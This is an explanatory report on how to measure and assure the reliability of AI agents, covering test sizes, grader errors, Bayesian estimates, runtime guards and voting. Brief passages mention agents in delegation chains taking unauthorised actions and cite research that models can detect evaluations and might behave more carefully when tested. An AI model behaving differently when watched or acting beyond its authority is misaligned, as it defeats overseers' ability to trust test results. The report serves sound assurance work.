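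A higher pass rate can even accompany worse behaviour. Pan and colleagues cite an experiment on chains of agents that delegate work to each other. In some cases, longer chains led to more unauthorised actions even when the agents completed more of their tasks.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence about teams. In one experiment, agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient below $1,000. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose a balance. In some runs a single agent did all the work, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents that all used the same model.

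The teams' programs generally caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than a single agent's program did. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview and about 35 for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second experiment, agents built a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation while attracting readers. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models in that experiment, at 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's results when working alone, or even in one team, were therefore a poor guide to its results in another team.

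Srinivasan and colleagues think that no agent on the teams took responsibility for the whole program. Each programmer kept to its own piece, which is normally sensible. But teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, notice that it missed sick patients, and fix the problem when they noticed it. In the sepsis experiment, these three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between single agents and teams.

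This explanation has weak points. A language model judged the agents' behaviour from their transcripts with access to each run's outcome, which may have biased it towards finding neglect in the bad runs. The requirement to support each judgement with a quotation limits this bias. The three behaviours also explained much less of the gap in the news experiment, and all the models were Anthropic's.

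Neither having the agents review each other's work nor giving them a group chat reliably closed the gap. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole program and put one agent in charge of meeting them, with permission to change anyone's code. This is close to what Leveson's argument implies, since it makes one agent responsible for controlling the whole program.

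### A million tasks a day

If an agent fails severely in one task out of 100,000, a company that runs it on a million tasks a day should expect ten severe failures a day. To expect fewer than one a year, the company would need a rate below one severe failure in 365 million tasks, or about 3 × 10⁻⁹ per task. The pass rate would look almost the same in both cases, at 99.999% or better.

The number of severe failures can also vary widely around an average of ten a day. If failures were independent, there would be more than 20 on only about one day in 600. But copies of one model share its faults, so one event can cause many failures at once. Suppose a bank changes its payment form and the model misreads the new layout. The company might have no severe failures for 99 days and 1,000 on the next. The average is still ten a day, but staff who can correct 20 mistakes a day could handle ten every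 day and would be overwhelmed by 1,000 at once.

Shared faults can also affect many companies at once. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, would have had no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank them, about 20% had none. Some of these were presumably weak candidates whom any careful recruiter would reject, so shared errors explain only part of the difference. But if the models misjudge an applicant in the same way, the next firm may not correct the mistake, and no firm would see the pattern in its own results.

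### Pass rates inside a wider argument

Pass rates are evidence, not a complete safety argument, but without them a safety argument would rest on little more than opinion. Test results for parts can also sometimes predict the behaviour of a whole. Tunctürk and colleagues used the separate results for their three models to predict that a majority vote would fail 3.6% to 6.2% of the time. The failure rate estimated from the votes themselves was 1.2% to 5.0%, so the prediction was roughly right and slightly pessimistic. This was an easy test, because the votes came from the same runs as the separate results, and there were only nine substances.

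The wider argument has to connect the measured results to the harm people care about. Suppose the accounts firm wants to claim that its system makes fewer than one seriously wrong payment in 100,000 tasks. It can start with the agent's results on payments, weighted by the firm's real mix of work. Next it must list the ways a wrong payment could happen, including cases where the agent does exactly as instructed, such as paying an invoice that a colleague has already paid by hand. The firm can never prove that the list is complete, but can use it to decide what to test.

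If a second agent checks the payments, the firm has to run both on the same cases and count the errors that both miss. It also has to test the assembled system, including the employees who approve large payments, because they may check less carefully once the agent has been right for months. Someone must also be responsible for the whole result and have the power to stop the system.

Tests will miss some risks, and the firm can guard against those by limiting what the agent can do. Pan and colleagues recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, but restricting its access as if it were an untrusted account. A $1,000 cap on each payment works even for mistakes that nobody thought of, though a thousand copies of the agent making the same mistake could still lose $1 million.

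How much assurance a pass rate provides depends on the agent's job. When an agent suggests titles for internal documents, its failures do little harm, don't affect one another and are easy to see, so the pass rate may be nearly all the evidence the firm needs. For an agent that pays invoices overnight, the firm mainly needs to show what happens when the agent makes a mistake.

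## How much testing would it take to demonstrate a target?

The shop with the refund agent set a limit of one serious failure in 10,000 requests and asked for 95% confidence that the agent meets it. To show this by testing alone, the shop would have to run about 30,000 requests without a serious failure.

If an agent fails on each request with probability *p*, and the requests are independent, it gets through *n* of them without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The shop wants an agent exactly at the limit to pass the test only 5% of the time. For a confidence level *C*, this means

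(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 1 − *C*, so *n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*).

When *p* is small, *n* is roughly 3/*p* at 95% confidence and 4.6/*p* at 99%.

| Limit | Failure-free runs for 95% confidence | Failure-free runs for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 460,515 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.6 million |
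| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.6 billion |

The same arithmetic applies to failures per hour. Demonstrating aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft.

A confidence level of 95% means that an agent that misses the limit would pass the test at most 5% of the time, which is different from a 95% chance that the agent meets the limit. If a company tests 20 agents that are all exactly at the limit, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them passes.

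### One failure changes the sum

If the tester is willing to accept up to *k* failures, *n* has to satisfy

1 − *C* = Σ (from *i* = 0 to *k*) of [*n*! / (*i*! (*n* − *i*)!)] *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ.

For a limit of one in 10,000, the shop needs about 47,400 runs if it allows one failure, 63,000 if it allows two and 77,500 if it allows three.

The shop has to choose the number of allowed failures before it starts testing. Suppose it plans to accept the agent after 29,956 runs without a failure, but sees one failure and extends the test to 47,400 runs, accepting the agent if it doesn't fail again. An agent whose failure rate is exactly at the limit now has two ways to pass, so its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

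An agent that meets the target can also fail the test. An agent with half the permitted failure rate has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 requests without a failure, and even one with a tenth of the permitted rate has only a 74% chance. A developer who wants to be fairly sure of passing therefore needs either a much longer test or an agent far better than the target.

### Why nobody can test to one in a billion

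*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published in 1993 by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, makes the classic case against such tests. They considered a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A single copy would run for over a million years, on average, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait for the first failure would still be 114 years.

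One possible shortcut is to measure how the failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs, then extrapolate the trend. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from six experimental programs. In one of them, the share of inputs that caused a failure fell from 98% to under 0.1% over six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target once programmers had removed 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years of testing. The other programs would need between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

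Another shortcut is to run several separately written programs and assume that they fail independently. Butler and Finelli give an example in which each program fails once in 100,000 hours and two programs fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failures. The testers might then conclude that the programs were independent and calculate a joint failure rate about 1,000 times too low.

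Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a period without failures. An observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, and sees no failures in time *t*₀, should give the system a probability of

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

of surviving a further time *t*. A thousand clean hours therefore give only even odds of another thousand. The shop's 30,000 clean requests would give it even odds on the next 30,000, and a 13% chance of getting through a whole year of 200,000 requests without a serious failure.

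A stronger conclusion requires a stronger prior belief. Littlewood and Strigini show that someone who tests a system for 1,000 hours can conclude that it will probably last a million hours only if they essentially believed that already. A developer's good record doesn't justify a strong enough belief. If all ten of a developer's earlier products met their targets, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will is 11/12, or about 92%. The remaining 8% chance of missing the target is far too high to support a claim of one in a billion.

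Daniels and Tudor note that even IEC 61508 acknowledges that statistical testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### Driving to safety

Self-driving cars have the same problem. In the 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far the cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as people. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

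This is the best case because it assumes that nobody dies. If the cars really had 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would need 11 billion miles, or about 500 years with the same fleet. If they had 5% fewer deaths, the test would need 215 billion miles.

Less serious events are much easier to test because they are more common. Kalra and Paddock found that 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to demonstrate an injury rate matching that of human drivers, and 1.6 million miles without a crash would do the same for the crash rate. The shop can likewise check its limit on minor failures, one in 100, with a few hundred requests, but that test would provide little evidence about serious failures.

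### Agents are cheap to test

The best reply to these arguments is that an office agent can be tested faster than an aircraft or a car. A flight computer has to respond ten times a second for years, so testers need years of flight. A refund request takes minutes, and a shop can run thousands of copies of the agent at once.

Butler and Finelli acknowledge that a program that acts rarely can be tested much faster than it is used. If it acts only once a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could expect to see the first failure of a one-in-a-billion system in 16 days. Their paper sets such programs aside because it is about real-time control.

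Ashmore reported in 2014 that a simple test set-up for a control program already in use ran 320 tests per second on each processor core. At that speed, one core could finish the 4.6 million tests needed to demonstrate a limit of one in a million in about four hours.

Agents are slower and more expensive to test, but the time and cost are still manageable. Suppose a simulated refund request takes five minutes and costs 50 cents, and the shop runs 1,000 simulations in parallel.

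| Limit | Test requests | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 2.5 hours | $15,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 25 hours | $150,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 28 years | $1.5 billion |

A limit of one in 10,000 or even 100,000 therefore seems within reach for a narrow agent. This doesn't contradict the older papers. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their argument, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) deny ever setting a numerical ceiling, though others often cite them for one. They say the limit depends on the system and on how much testing somebody can pay for, and they accept that fast computers have made very long tests feasible. But once enough tests can be run, the result depends on whether the simulated environment and the answer-checking program can be trusted.

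### Thirty thousand runs of 300 tasks

The formula applies only to independent runs on a representative mix of requests. Running 300 test requests 100 times each is a much weaker test than the total of 30,000 runs makes it look, though it is the easiest way to reach that total.

Suppose the agent always fails on one kind of request, which makes up 1 in 1,000 requests, and never fails on the others. Its failure rate is then ten times the shop's limit. A sample of 300 different requests would include none of that kind 74% of the time, and then all 30,000 runs would succeed. The shop therefore needs to test many different requests.

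A language model can write thousands of test requests, but they may be too similar and omit the unusual ones that real customers send. If 1% of real requests are of a kind missing from the test, and the agent fails on 5% of those, these failures alone add 0.0005 to the failure rate, five times the limit. The shop's safest source is a random sample of its own past requests, which follows its operational profile, at least as it was last year.

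The shop can't make 30,000 real payments, so it also needs a copy of its order database and payment system for the agent to act on, and probably another model to play the customer. Any difference between the copy and the real systems leaves a gap in the evidence. For example, the real payment system might time out after sending the money, which could lead the agent to pay twice, and a test on a copy that never times out can't reveal this.

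### The grader's mistakes

Butler and Finelli warned that checking an answer can take longer than producing it. In Ashmore's tests, the checking program took most of the time, and the control program could run about a million cases per second on its own.

If two people each spent five minutes reviewing each of 30,000 requests, the review would take 5,000 hours and cost far more than the $15,000 for the runs. The shop will therefore want an automatic grader, whose errors matter as much as the agent's.

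Let *f* be the share of good runs that the grader wrongly fails, and *m* the share of real failures that it misses. The measured failure rate is then

*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*.

If *f* is 0.1%, a perfect agent has a measured failure rate of 0.1%, ten times the shop's limit. In 30,000 runs it would have about 30 false alarms. More runs don't lower the measured rate. The shop could try to subtract the false alarms, but it would need about 270,000 runs to tell a measured rate of 0.10% from one of 0.11%, and even then a perfect agent would pass only half the time. This calculation assumes the shop knows *f* exactly. Wrong answer keys, like those in the airline benchmark, have the same effect as a high *f*.

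False alarms are fairly easy to handle, because people can review all 30 by hand. Missed failures are more dangerous, since nobody looks at a run that passed. If the grader misses 20% of failures at random, the shop can compensate with 25% more runs. But the grader may miss every failure of a certain kind, such as refunds that follow an outdated policy, and no number of extra runs would reveal them. This is quite likely if the grader is a language model, because models tend to make the same mistakes.

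The shop can test the grader by planting failures, though someone has to think of them first. If the grader catches all of 299 varied examples of bad runs, the shop can be 95% confident that the grader misses fewer than 1% of failures like those.

### The tested agent and the live one

If a run fails and the developer edits the prompt, the count goes back to zero, as it would have at Sizewell B. The developer also needs new requests for the next test, because a prompt adjusted until it passes one set may do worse on others.

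The model also has to behave the same way in tests as it does in use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could tell test transcripts from real ones far better than chance. If an agent is more careful when it detects a test, it could have a perfect test record and still fail often in live use.

### Starting from a cautious belief

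Several methods try to support a stronger claim with fewer tests by using other information. Bayesian methods start with a belief about the failure rate, called a prior, and update it with test results. Choosing the prior is difficult because the answer depends heavily on it when the target is strict.

Conservative Bayesian inference minimizes what an expert has to specify. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) start from a single statement of the expert's confidence in a claim and assume the worst about everything the expert does not specify.

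Suppose an expert believes with probability *q* that the agent's failure rate is at most *s*, and the shop wants to show that it is below a looser limit *p*. In the worst case, the agent's failure rate is exactly *s* if the expert is right and only just above *p* if the expert is wrong. After *n* runs without a failure, the probability that the agent meets the limit is then at least

*q*(1 − *s*)ⁿ / [*q*(1 − *s*)ⁿ + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ].

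The table shows how many clean runs the shop would need to reach a 95% probability if its limit is one in 10,000 and the expert claims one in 100,000.

| Expert's confidence in the stricter claim | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 80% | 17,300 |
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 95% | None |

The result is a probability that this particular agent meets the limit, which is what most people want to know. But any reduction in testing comes entirely from the expert's confidence before testing. If the expert is 50% confident that the agent meets the limit, the shop needs slightly more runs than with the standard formula. If the expert is 95% confident, it needs no test runs.

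The formula is a mathematical result and needs no experimental check, but the expert's confidence needs evidence. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observes that when expensive analyses find accidents improbable enough to allow operation, they are often wrong. For conventional software, Littlewood and Strigini suggest using evidence of good development practice to estimate the chance that a program has no faults. Nobody could seriously claim that a language model has no faults, so an expert's confidence in an agent would have to come from another source, such as the record of a very similar agent.

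### A small case of HIP-LLM

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues showed how GPT-4o's failure rate depends on the mix of questions. Their method, HIP-LLM, replaces the single prior with a range of priors, so its result is also a range.

Their example of a prior is an assessor who expects a model to succeed on 80% to 90% of tasks, with as much confidence as 30 to 100 earlier observations would justify. In a simplified version of the method, the assessor treats this belief as imaginary test results and adds them to the real ones. If the prior success rate is *μ* and it counts as *ν* observations, then after *C* successes in *N* tests the expected success rate is

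(*μν* + *C*) / (*ν* + *N*).

Suppose an agent succeeds on 190 of 200 lookups. The most pessimistic prior (80%, worth 100 observations) gives an estimate of 270/300, or 90%. The most optimistic one (90%, worth 30 observations) gives 217/230, or 94.3%. The raw pass rate of 95% is above this range because even the optimistic assessor expected a lower rate.

Suppose the agent also succeeds on 16 of 20 payments. The same two priors give 80% and 86%. If lookups are 90% of the work and payments 10%, the overall success rate is

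0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 80% = 89%

with the pessimistic prior, and 93.5% with the optimistic one.

HIP-LLM can also predict the results of a series of future tasks. The chance that the next ten lookups all succeed is between 35% and 57%. This range is much wider than for a single lookup, so a company that cares about long runs of success should ask for this figure.

Unlike this sketch, the full method also estimates *μ* and *ν* from the results. If the assessor has put lookups and payments in the same domain, good results on lookups also raise the estimate for payments. This helps when there are few payments to test, but it would be misleading if payments were difficult for reasons unrelated to lookups.

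Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tried the method on benchmark results and compared it with other methods in simulations where they knew the true failure rates. They assume every task starts in a fresh session and the grader's verdicts are correct, and they exclude agents whose tasks depend on one another through memory or tools. The method could still suit a refund agent that keeps no memory, if the shop counts a whole request as one task. But for a limit of one failure in 10,000 tasks, a prior equivalent to 100 observations would barely help, so the shop would still need tens of thousands of tests.

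### Predicting failures too rare to see

Other researchers try to estimate how often a model produces an output that random testing would almost never find. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared two approaches. One is importance sampling, which searches for inputs that lead to the rare output, tests those more often than they would normally occur, and then corrects for the extra testing. If *P*(*x*) is the normal probability of input *x* and *Q*(*x*) its probability in the test, each failure counts as

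*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*)

of a failure. An input that the testers chose 1,000 times too often counts for a thousandth. The other approach fits a curve to the numbers inside the model and extends it to estimate how often they would reach the values that produce the output.

Wu and Hilton tested both approaches on very small language models by estimating the probabilities of single tokens, which ranged from about one in 100,000 to one in a billion. They found the true probabilities by running billions of random inputs, while each method used only tens of thousands. Importance sampling did better than extending the curve, and both did better than ordinary random testing.

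These results come from much simpler settings than an agent, which produces thousands of tokens and depends on outside tools. Importance sampling also requires knowing how likely each input is in normal use, and nobody knows that for customers' messages. But the shop could apply the idea to broad categories of requests. Suppose only 2% of requests can lead to a serious failure, because the agent has no access to money or private data in the rest. An overall limit of one in 10,000 then allows one failure in every 200 risky requests, which the shop can demonstrate with 598 clean runs instead of 29,956. The difficult part is making sure that the other 98% can't lead to a serious failure.

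In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict how a model will behave when many more people use it. They start with the probability that each test query produces a particular bad output, which is tiny for most queries but much higher for a few. They found that the highest probabilities grow predictably as the number of queries increases, so they could extend the trend from a small test to a large release.

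As a simplified example, suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of producing a bad output, the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 100,000 chance, and the riskiest of 10,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The trend suggests that the riskiest of 100,000 would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance.

Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts worked for several behaviours, including help with dangerous chemistry and attempts to gain power, on sets of queries up to a thousand times as large as the test set. The method assumes that later queries come from the same source as the test queries and that the trend continues. The shop could use it to predict a failure that becomes gradually more likely as requests get stranger, but not one with a separate cause, such as a bug that appears only on 29 February.

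### Evidence from live use

Live use avoids several of these problems because the requests, tools and customers are real. It can also provide a lot of evidence. By March 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven over 220 million miles, according to Quartz (2026). That is about four-fifths of the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated for the case with no deaths. The cars had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers on the same routes. This result applies only to the kind of roads they drove on, which were urban and mapped in advance.

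Results for smaller areas are less certain. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, studied about 50 million driverless miles and found 81% fewer injury crashes than for human drivers. The overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo reports that a typical human driver would have had about 1.2 serious crashes over the 5.4 million miles its cars drove in Atlanta. A human driver would therefore have about a 30% chance of having none, so the Atlanta miles alone could not show much about serious crashes.

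The shop receives 200,000 requests a year, so it would collect 30,000 in about eight weeks. It would need 18 months to demonstrate a limit of one in 100,000, which is three times as long as its claim remains valid. Testing an agent in live use is also risky. If the true failure rate is one in 1,000, the first 30,000 requests will include about 30 serious failures. Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies for this reason, and the shop could begin with small refunds.

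Failures in live use are also easier to miss. A customer who receives too much money may not complain, and a leak of private data may stay hidden for months. A shop that counts only complaints will underestimate the failure rate, so it also needs to check a random sample of finished requests.

Strictly, an update also resets the count of live requests to zero. The shop can rerun its simulated tests in a few hours, but repeating the live use would take another eight weeks.

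The shop may be able to keep some of the old evidence by running both versions of the agent on the same stored requests. If the new version acts differently on a share *d* of them, its failure rate can't be more than the old rate plus *d*. A program can compare two payments without knowing which is right, so people need to review only the differences. With a limit of one in 10,000, however, *d* has to be tiny or reviewers have to check nearly all the differences. An agent that varies from run to run will also produce differences even when nothing has changed. And if the supplier replaces the model without telling its customers, the shop won't know to run the comparison.

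## Can an unreliable agent be part of a system that meets a target?

When a system with a complex component must meet a strict target, engineers usually add a simpler, separate component and apply the target to that instead. For an agent, this component is a guard, which checks or blocks the agent's actions before they take effect. The agent can then be wrong fairly often, as long as the guard rarely lets a dangerous action through.

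### Interlocks, fallbacks and checkers

The simplest guard is an interlock, which makes an action impossible under a fixed condition. A microwave oven cuts its power whenever someone opens the door. Similarly, a payment system can reject every transfer above $500 that an agent attempts. A line in the prompt that forbids large payments is not an interlock, because the agent can ignore it. Pan and colleagues recommend turning an agent's written rules into permissions and independent checks that it "cannot waive".

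Other guards take over control. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how one saved a student pilot in May 2016. The student passed out in an F-16 during a hard turn, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor shouted over the radio three times without effect. Then an automatic system levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

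This arrangement resembles the Simplex architecture, which pairs a capable but not fully verified component with a simple, fully verified fallback. A monitor gives control to the fallback when the system nears the limit of safe operation. The fallback only has to keep the system safe, not do the main component's job. For example, it might stop a car or make an aircraft climb.

The F-16's guard works the same way whoever is flying, so engineers don't have to verify a guard again each time they change the main controller, as Hobbs and colleagues point out. This is very useful for agents, because suppliers often replace the underlying model. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the main controller, and the arithmetic below shows why.

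A third arrangement pairs a doer with a checker, and works best when checking is much easier than doing. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for tasks with a precise definition of success. A language model writes a program or a proof, a conventional checker tests it, and any errors go back to the model for another attempt. Users don't have to trust the model, but they do have to trust the checker and the definition of success, since a valid proof of the wrong statement can pass the check.

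Designers can combine these arrangements. *GURU* (2026) proposes a system for engineering and operating critical equipment in which AI agents do the work, a rules engine accepts or rejects it, and validated conventional algorithms serve as the fallback.

### Acting before it is too late

A guard has to act while there is still a way out. Hobbs and colleagues use the example of a car heading for a wall. The car may not have hit anything yet, but if it is two feet from the wall at 100 miles per hour, no guard can save it. If the brakes can slow the car at a rate *a* and the wall is at a distance *d*, the highest safe speed is

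√(2*ad*).

A car with good brakes (8 metres per second squared) that is 50 metres from a wall can stop in time from a speed of up to about 28 metres per second, or 100 kilometres per hour. The guard has to brake before the car exceeds the maximum safe speed for its distance from the wall.

Many of an agent's actions can't be stopped once they start. A guard that reads the outbox after an agent sends an email can report a leak but can't prevent it. Long jobs need to be reversible at every stage. For example, a guard might let an agent start moving a database only after someone has made a copy and successfully restored it.

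### How reliable does the guard have to be?

Suppose an agent proposes a dangerous action once in 10,000 tasks and does 1,000 tasks a year. The guard then faces 0.1 demands a year, or one every ten years. The company will tolerate 5 × 10⁻⁵ accidents a year, which is one in 20,000 years. Dividing the tolerable accident rate by the demand rate, as in Omron's formula, gives

5 × 10⁻⁵ / 0.1 = 5 × 10⁻⁴.

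The guard can therefore miss at most one dangerous proposal in 2,000, which falls in the SIL 3 band. If the same agent does more work, the guard must miss a smaller fraction of them.

| Tasks a year | Dangerous proposals a year | Share the guard may miss | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | SIL 3 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | SIL 4 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | The low-demand table no longer applies |

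Above one demand a year, the standard limits dangerous failures per hour instead. For the busiest agent in the table, the guard may break at most

5 × 10⁻⁵ / 8,760 ≈ 5.7 × 10⁻⁹ times per hour,

which is in the SIL 4 band for high demand.

This hourly figure suits a guard that works until it breaks and then stays broken. A guard made of software rules is more likely to keep running but miss certain kinds of dangerous action. In that case the 5 × 10⁻⁶ in the table is the better measure, and it is stricter than anything in the low-demand SIL table. IEC 61511, the process-plant version of the standard, allows either measure at high demand and gives no guidance on choosing between them, according to a note from NTNU, a Norwegian university. The company should probably calculate both and meet the stricter one.

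The agent's own reliability still matters. If the busiest agent proposed a dangerous action once in a million tasks instead of once in 10,000, its guard would again receive 0.1 demands a year and need to meet SIL 3.

The company also has to count demands from every source. Chemical engineers call this kind of calculation layer of protection analysis, and Chambers compares two ways of doing it, one for each cause of an accident separately and one for all causes together. Suppose an agent's own mistakes, bad data and software faults each produce 0.1 dangerous proposals a year. A guard that misses 5 × 10⁻⁴ of them meets the company's target for each cause separately, but the total accident rate is three times what the company will tolerate. Attackers are harder to include, because someone who finds a way to make the agent propose a dangerous payment can do it 1,000 times in an afternoon.

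### Testing the guard instead of the agent

A guard makes a strict target much easier to demonstrate. Without one, the agent doing 1,000 tasks a year would need a failure rate below 5 × 10⁻⁸ per task, and showing this with 95% confidence would take about 60 million test tasks with no failures. With a guard, the company needs about 30,000 test tasks with no dangerous proposals to show that the agent makes one less than once in 10,000 tasks. It then needs about 6,000 dangerous proposals, all blocked, to show that the guard misses fewer than one in 2,000. The testers can write these proposals themselves and send them straight to the guard.

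The saving depends on the guard catching the agent's real mistakes as reliably as the ones in the test. A guard that is a second copy of the agent's model might block all 6,000 of the testers' proposals, then approve a fraudulent invoice that it misreads in the same way as the agent. Copies of a model often fail on the same tasks, so the guard's miss rate on the agent's own errors could be far above one in 2,000.

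To claim SIL 3, the company would also have to write the guard's software using the methods the standard recommends, which is realistic for a few hundred lines of ordinary code but not for a language model.

The guard may also be switched off without anyone noticing. Chambers (2016), in slides for Britain's Health and Safety Laboratory, gives the usual approximation for equipment with hidden faults:

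average probability of failure on demand = *λT*/2,

where *λ* is the rate of hidden dangerous faults and *T* is the time between tests. If a software update accidentally disables the guard once every 20 years, and staff test it once a year, the probability that it is off when needed is 0.025, or 50 times the limit. If a program sends the guard a fake dangerous proposal every morning, the probability falls to about 0.00007. This test is cheap and worth doing, but it can't reveal a rule that nobody wrote.

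Most published agent guards miss far more than one dangerous action in 2,000. Bensalem and colleagues cite AgentSpec, a language for writing rules that limit what an agent does. It prevented over 90% of unsafe runs by coding agents. If a guard misses 10%, the company in the example should expect an accident every 100 years instead of every 20,000. In tests with robots, AgentSpec prevented every hazardous action. That result is encouraging, but the tests would have to include about 6,000 varied dangerous actions to support the SIL 3 figure.

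### Three guards at three times

Bensalem and colleagues think no single guard can be enough, because the information needed for different checks becomes available at different times. They propose three layers and explain them with the example of a care-home robot that has to visit three rooms, check on the residents, bring water if needed and avoid disturbing anyone's rest.

The user layer checks the plan before the robot moves. It rejects a plan that enters a room during a rest period or takes a camera through a bathroom. The operational layer then uses sensor data to check whether the robot may act in the current conditions. It might block a visit to a room where a medical procedure is under way, or allow the robot through a dim corridor only at low speed. The functional layer controls the robot's movement. It stops the robot when a resident steps in front of it and limits the force of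 its arm.

Each layer guarantees something that the next one assumes, so engineers call this an assume-guarantee design. The probability that the whole system is safe is

P(user layer works) × P(operational layer works, given that the user layer has) × P(functional layer works, given that both others have).

With illustrative figures based loosely on published tests, this gives

0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 ≈ 0.86.

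The system would therefore be unsafe in about one run out of seven. Adding layers doesn't lower this rate, because each layer covers a different danger and all of them have to work. For the three-layer system to fail in no more than one run out of 2,000, each layer could fail in only about one out of 6,000. Improving the other layers also can't fully make up for a weak one. In the same example, worse sensors cut the operational layer's overall success rate from 90% to 75%, which lowers the guaranteed minimum for the whole system from 77% to 62%. Raising the other two layers to 99% brings that minimum back only to 73%.

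The example also shows that these probabilities are hard to choose. Bensalem and colleagues calculate the system's safety with a second formula that should give the same answer. It gives 0.83 instead, because the assumed inputs are inconsistent with each other.

Bensalem and colleagues claim to prove that at least three layers are necessary. Their proof counts one guard that checks at three different times as three hidden layers, so it is about when to check rather than how many components to build. This is still useful advice for an office agent, such as a refund system, which could check the policy before the agent starts, the state of the order just before payment, and the payment itself as it goes through.

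Several problems remain open. The probabilities must be estimated from real runs, but each step of a run depends on the earlier ones, so the standard statistical methods don't apply directly. If several layers use the same language model, one fault may defeat them all. The estimates also go out of date when the model is replaced or conditions change. The proposal covers only single agents, although one agent can be misled by messages from another. It also has no theory of usefulness, so a guard that blocked everything would count as perfectly safe. Bensalem and colleagues accept that their formulas are goals for certification and can't yet certify a real system.

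### A million steps without an error

Voting is another way to build a reliable system from unreliable parts. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applies voting to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

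The team used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that got roughly one move in 1,000 wrong. At that rate, the model had practically no chance of solving the puzzle alone, so the team made every move a separate task. Each call to the model included only the strategy, the current position and the previous move. The system repeated each call until one answer was three votes ahead of every other.

If the model is right with probability *p*, and there is only one competing wrong answer, the answer that first gets *k* votes ahead is right with probability

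1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ).

With one error in 1,000, a lead of two votes would give a 35% chance of completing all the moves correctly, and a lead of three would give 99.9%. The required lead, and so the number of votes per move, grows very slowly with the length of the task. The system also threw away very long or badly formatted answers, which often came from faulty reasoning, and it solved the whole puzzle without a mistake.

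### Voting can't remove shared errors

Voting works because random errors differ from run to run, so the right answer gets the most votes. If the model usually makes the same mistake at a particular step, voting lowers accuracy. For example, if the model is right only 40% of the time at a step, requiring a lead of three votes gives the right answer 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten gives it only 2% of the time.

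Meyerson and colleagues saw signs of this. They first tested two runs of the model on 10,000 random steps and found no step where both were wrong. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong at no more than one or two steps of the full puzzle. The actual number was much higher until the system discarded suspicious answers. One step took 18 votes to decide. In two of the wrong answers there, the model mistook disk 14 for the top disk on a peg, which was disk 2, apparently because it read the list of disks from the wrong end. The right answer won because the model read the list correctly in most samples.

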